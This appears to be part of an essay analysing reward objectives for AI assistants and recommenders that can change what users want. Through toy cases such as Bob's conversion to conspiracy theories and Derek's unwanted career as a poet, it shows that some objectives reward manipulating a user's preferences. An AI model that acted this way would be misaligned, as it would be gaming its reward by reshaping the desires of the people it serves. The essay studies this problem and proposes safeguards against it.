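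The case against real-time reward also depends on comparing ratings across different states of mind. Since choices reveal only differences in reward, we can subtract 200 from both of the converted Bob's ratings without changing his choices. He would then rate the material −100 and its absence −300. Over ten steps, converting him would earn −1,000 in real-time reward, while leaving him alone would still earn 100. Final reward would also favour leaving him alone. A system that learned only from Bob's choices could not tell which set of ratings was right, yet its decision whether to convert him would depend on that. Initial reward avoids this problem because it doesn't require comparing ratings across states of mind.

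Someone might object that Bob's original self would have rated conversion much lower than −100 if it were really so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep giving more extreme ratings indefinitely.

### The poet

In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, however, he hates it.

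Under initial reward, the assistant makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, even though his real-time reward is then −10 per step. It would do the same at −1,000, because only the ambitious Derek's ratings count. So although initial reward gives no credit for satisfying new desires, a system can still change what someone wants as a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted.

Real-time reward handles this case much better because it counts Derek's misery, so the assistant leaves him alone. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him to be a poet until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he is ambitious again at the end and approves of the poetry.

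Derek's case is harder than Bob's for someone who thinks past desires count. His wish to be a poet was sincere, uncoerced and not conditional on his continuing to have it. A defender of past desires can still decline to make him one, because his later aversion may outweigh his old ambition. But an assistant that counts only the initial desire cannot make that comparison.

### Five other objectives

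The other objectives are attempts to avoid these results. Each needs a short explanation of what it measures and what it costs.

| Objective | How it assesses what the system does | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the reward functions the person would probably have had at each step without the system | Helping her develop better preferences than she would have had anyway |
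| Constrained real-time | By real-time reward, but only among policies that leave her development as it would have been | Teaching, therapy and other help that works by changing her |
| Myopic | By her current reward function, looking one step ahead | Planning, and any help that pays off later |
| Privileged | By one reward function that the designer considers correct | Neutrality about what is worth wanting |
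| ParetoUD | By whether every state of mind she could reach rates the policy at least as highly as inaction | Most actions on which those states of mind disagree |

Natural shifts reward doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would have remained ambitious, so the assistant serves that ambition and makes him a poet. Privileged reward has the same result if the designer decides to serve the ambitious Derek.

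A myopic system can't plan to convert Bob for the sake of later rewards, but it will keep showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already wants them. It may also choose clickbait, which pleases readers immediately but makes them distrust later recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. It is also hard to know whether a system is really myopic. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender that always picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session, and then retrains on the results, approaches the behaviour of one that plans over the whole session, if its predictions are accurate enough.

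ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. For a policy π, the inaction policy π₀ and every state of mind θ the person could reach, it requires

EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, π₀)

where EU is the expected total reward as θ would score it. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it couldn't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and remaining undecided is the worst outcome by every version of Taylor's preferences. The system may therefore encourage either career.

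ParetoUD forbids an action if the person would object to it in any state of mind they could reach, even one that only manipulation would produce. Suppose an assistant could teach Bob to check his sources, and he would welcome the lessons. If the assistant could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate them, ParetoUD would forbid the lessons, even though the assistant has no intention of changing him that way. ParetoUD may therefore forbid more actions when a system has more ways of changing someone.

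ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This passes the test because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But his real-time reward falls from −1 to −5 a day. The anxiety seems not to affect the comparison because the anxious Charlie would be anxious whether he drank one unit or two.

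### How much the examples prove

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, but one counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't always safe, though not how often it would fail. Real-time reward produces a clearly undesirable policy in only one of the five examples where they assess the resulting policies. That example is Bob's, and the verdict there depends on comparing ratings that can't be put on a common scale using choices.

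They judge none of the policies produced by the constrained objective or ParetoUD clearly undesirable, but these policies recommend very little. Constrained real-time reward leads to inaction in all five examples, and ParetoUD in four. The examples may exaggerate this, because most offer only a choice between influencing someone and doing nothing. A real assistant can also book a train or correct a spelling mistake, which hardly affects what anyone wants. But the constrained objective requires the person to develop exactly as they would have without the system, and even a useful train booking might change that slightly. In practice, a designer would have to allow some influence and decide how much.

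Inaction is also harder to define than it looks. In the clickbait example, the researchers count serving ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If an assistant has planned someone's evenings for two years, suddenly stopping might change her more than continuing. Carroll and colleagues respond that designers should be especially cautious where inaction is hard to define, but designers can't be cautious without some idea of what the system should refrain from doing.

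Experiments can help estimate what would happen without a system. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. In an earlier experiment with 689,003 users, changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. Emotions and political attitudes are not desires, but researchers could measure desires in a similar way by withdrawing an assistant from a random group of users. The assistant would already have influenced that group, however, so the experiment would not provide a comparison with people who had never used it.

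### Bykvist's marriage case

A person's own choices can also change what she wants. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a bachelor deciding whether to marry. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and prefer to be single, but if he stays single, he will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married.

The table uses ratings Bykvist gives for a choice of this kind. A positive number means the man favours a life as a whole, a negative number means he dislikes it, and zero means he is neutral.

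| The life he leads | How he rates being single | How he rates being married |
|---|---|---|
| Single | −2 | 0 |
| Married | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist thinks we should compare how much the man would favour each life while leading it. He would rate single life −2 and married life 6, so marriage is better for him even though he would then wish he had stayed single. We don't need to subtract anything for that regret, because his rating of married life already includes it. His opinion of a life he isn't leading doesn't affect how good that life would be for him.

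Bykvist's method differs from letting a person's actual preferences decide. In another of his cases, a philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. If his actual preferences determine what is best for him, Oxford is best only if he goes there, which doesn't help him decide. Bykvist's method can still give an answer if the philosopher would love one life and only like the other.

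Bykvist's method also conflicts directly with the view of Carroll and colleagues. In an example of theirs, a person rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once the system has influenced her, she rates being left alone 25 and being influenced 20. She would always rather be left alone, but she gets more real-time reward if the system influences her. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the preference she has both before and after being influenced. On Bykvist's method, the influenced life seems better for her, since she would rate it 20 while leading it but would rate the uninfluenced life only 5 while leading that one. He explicitly rejects the principle that a life is better for someone if she would prefer it whichever life she led.

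These positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Bykvist asks what makes a life good for the person who leads it, while Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should do to her. Someone could accept that a system's influence would make her life better and still deny that an assistant may impose that influence against a preference she would never give up.

The same reply is available in Bob's case, where Bykvist's comparison would otherwise seem to favour conversion by 100 to 10. Bykvist assumes that the desires he compares are already suitable for measuring well-being, which on many theories means they must be rational, autonomous and authentic. A defender of his method can therefore exclude the converted Bob's preferences if conspiracy theories produced them by deceiving him. But the method includes no test for when influence makes a preference unsuitable. Bykvist also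 assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, whereas Bob has both sets of preferences within one life.

His use of zero could help designers, though. A person may be able to say what she favours, what she dislikes and what leaves her indifferent, even if her choices don't show it. If Bob would be indifferent to a blank screen both before and after his conversion, the assistant can rate the screen zero in both states. It would still have to assume that a rating of 100 represents the same strength of feeling in each.

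### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

Bykvist leaves open whether a person benefits if someone gives her a new desire and then satisfies it, but he describes one way a desire theory could give the wrong answer. Suppose wanting not to have a headache just means preferring its absence to its presence. Then a woman could improve her life by cultivating that want and satisfying it every day she has no headache. Bykvist thinks this conclusion is mistaken, because most people dislike headaches but feel neutral about not having one. He would count something as positively good for her only if she favours it.

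Parfit's example of an addictive drug seems to involve the same mistake. Someone injects you with a drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose. The desire will become painful if you don't satisfy it. He then promises you a lifetime's supply. It is hard to believe he has done you a favour by giving you thousands of desires you can easily satisfy. If you see the injections only as a way to avoid pain, you don't favour them in Bykvist's sense.

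However, an assistant could also create desires for things people positively enjoy. Suppose it gets a man interested in a daily puzzle, and he comes to look forward to it every morning. According to Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, having a satisfied desire is no better than not having the desire, but having a frustrated one is worse. On this view, the puzzles do the man no good in themselves. If we apply it to Bob by changing every positive rating to zero, converting him earns −100 over ten steps and leaving him alone earns zero, so the system has no reason to convert him.

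But Fehige's view seems to imply that a person who wants nothing is as well off as anyone can be. On this view, an assistant could do as much good by removing an ambition as by helping to fulfil it. Most people disagree, and many of the best things in their lives satisfy desires that a teacher or friend gave them.

It may matter whether the person would have welcomed the new desire beforehand. A man who asks a friend to help him appreciate opera has invited the change, but Bob would have objected to his. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a person's preferences about changes to their own reward function, and suggest adding one. Derek's case shows that prior approval wouldn't be enough, because he would have been delighted if someone had offered to make him a poet.

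### Constructive Alignment and final preferences

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and proposes limits on how they do it. The system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. One of these, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person, judging by her preferences at the end, not be too dissatisfied with what happened compared with readily available alternatives.

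This constraint uses final preferences better than maximising final reward does. A system that maximises final reward gains by making a person more enthusiastic, whereas a constrained system gains nothing by raising her approval beyond the required level. But a system that had converted Bob would pass the test easily, since he would approve of everything it had shown him. Bykvist's cases raise a different problem. If we measure dissatisfaction by the gap between the ratings, the bachelor's is 2 whichever life he chooses, so with a tolerance below 2 the assistant could not help him pursue either. The philosopher has no regrets either way, so the test gives the assistant no basis for advising him.

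Another constraint limits how far the system may move the person from where she would have been under a baseline policy. The baseline need not be inaction. For an AI tutor it might be what a human tutor would have done. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ under the baseline)

The sum of these gaps must stay within a budget, and no single gap may exceed a maximum. These limits would prevent Bob's conversion if the designer set them low enough, though the formula has some odd consequences. *Constructive Alignment* describes the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far apart the two sets of preferences are, not how quickly they separated. Because the gaps are summed, a lasting change also keeps using the budget. If learning to enjoy chess moved someone 0.2 from the baseline,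 keeping the interest for 100 steps would use 20 units, even if she changed only once.

Comparing averages causes a more serious problem. Suppose a system is equally likely to push someone far to the political left or equally far to the right. Her expected preferences would be the same as without the system, so the gap would be zero even though the system was certain to change her radically. A designer could avoid this by measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging the distances.

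The constraint on beliefs is more promising. Under it, the system must not increase a person's expected factual error on matters that shape her preferences. This provides the information missing from the comparison between Bob and Diana, since Bob's conversion depends on false beliefs and Diana's change of mood does not. But the constraint wouldn't catch every objectionable change. A system could make Bob hate his neighbours by showing him carefully selected true stories about them, and he might end up with no more false beliefs than before.

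The remaining constraints concern conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants. A system that followed them would probably tend to avoid making Derek a poet if he couldn't easily stop. But *Constructive Alignment* doesn't specify the measures or tolerances, and it doesn't test the proposal on anyone. The proposal avoids the objection to final reward only to the extent that the other constraints prevent the system from manipulating the person before she gives her final verdict.

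### If the assistant caused the change in the log

Suppose again that the assistant recommended the band in month 18, and that this caused the woman's preferences to switch in month 19. Study had led band practice by about 1.39, and after the switch band practice led by the same amount. If we take month 1 as the start, initial reward favours an evening of study in month 25. Real-time and myopic reward favour band practice, as does final reward if her new preference lasts.

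Under natural shifts reward, the assistant needs to know how likely it is that she would have changed anyway. If that probability is p, study's advantage is

(1 − p) · 1.39 − p · 1.39

so the assistant should plan band practice only if p is above one half. The log can't reveal p, because it shows only what happened after the recommendation. The designer would have to compare her with similar people who never received it. If two in ten of them switched to a band by month 25, study would be ahead by about 0.83.

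Under ParetoUD, the assistant may plan either study or band practice if she would have preferred each to an empty evening both before and after the change, just as it may encourage Taylor to become a cook or a teacher. The log doesn't show whether she would have, since every recorded choice is between those two activities.

The answers also depend on which moment the designer treats as the start. If the designer retrains the assistant in month 25 and starts from there, her love of the band becomes her initial preference and part of the baseline for judging any further influence. Initial reward and natural shifts reward would then both favour band practice for the coming evening, even if she would never have joined a band without the assistant's recommendation.
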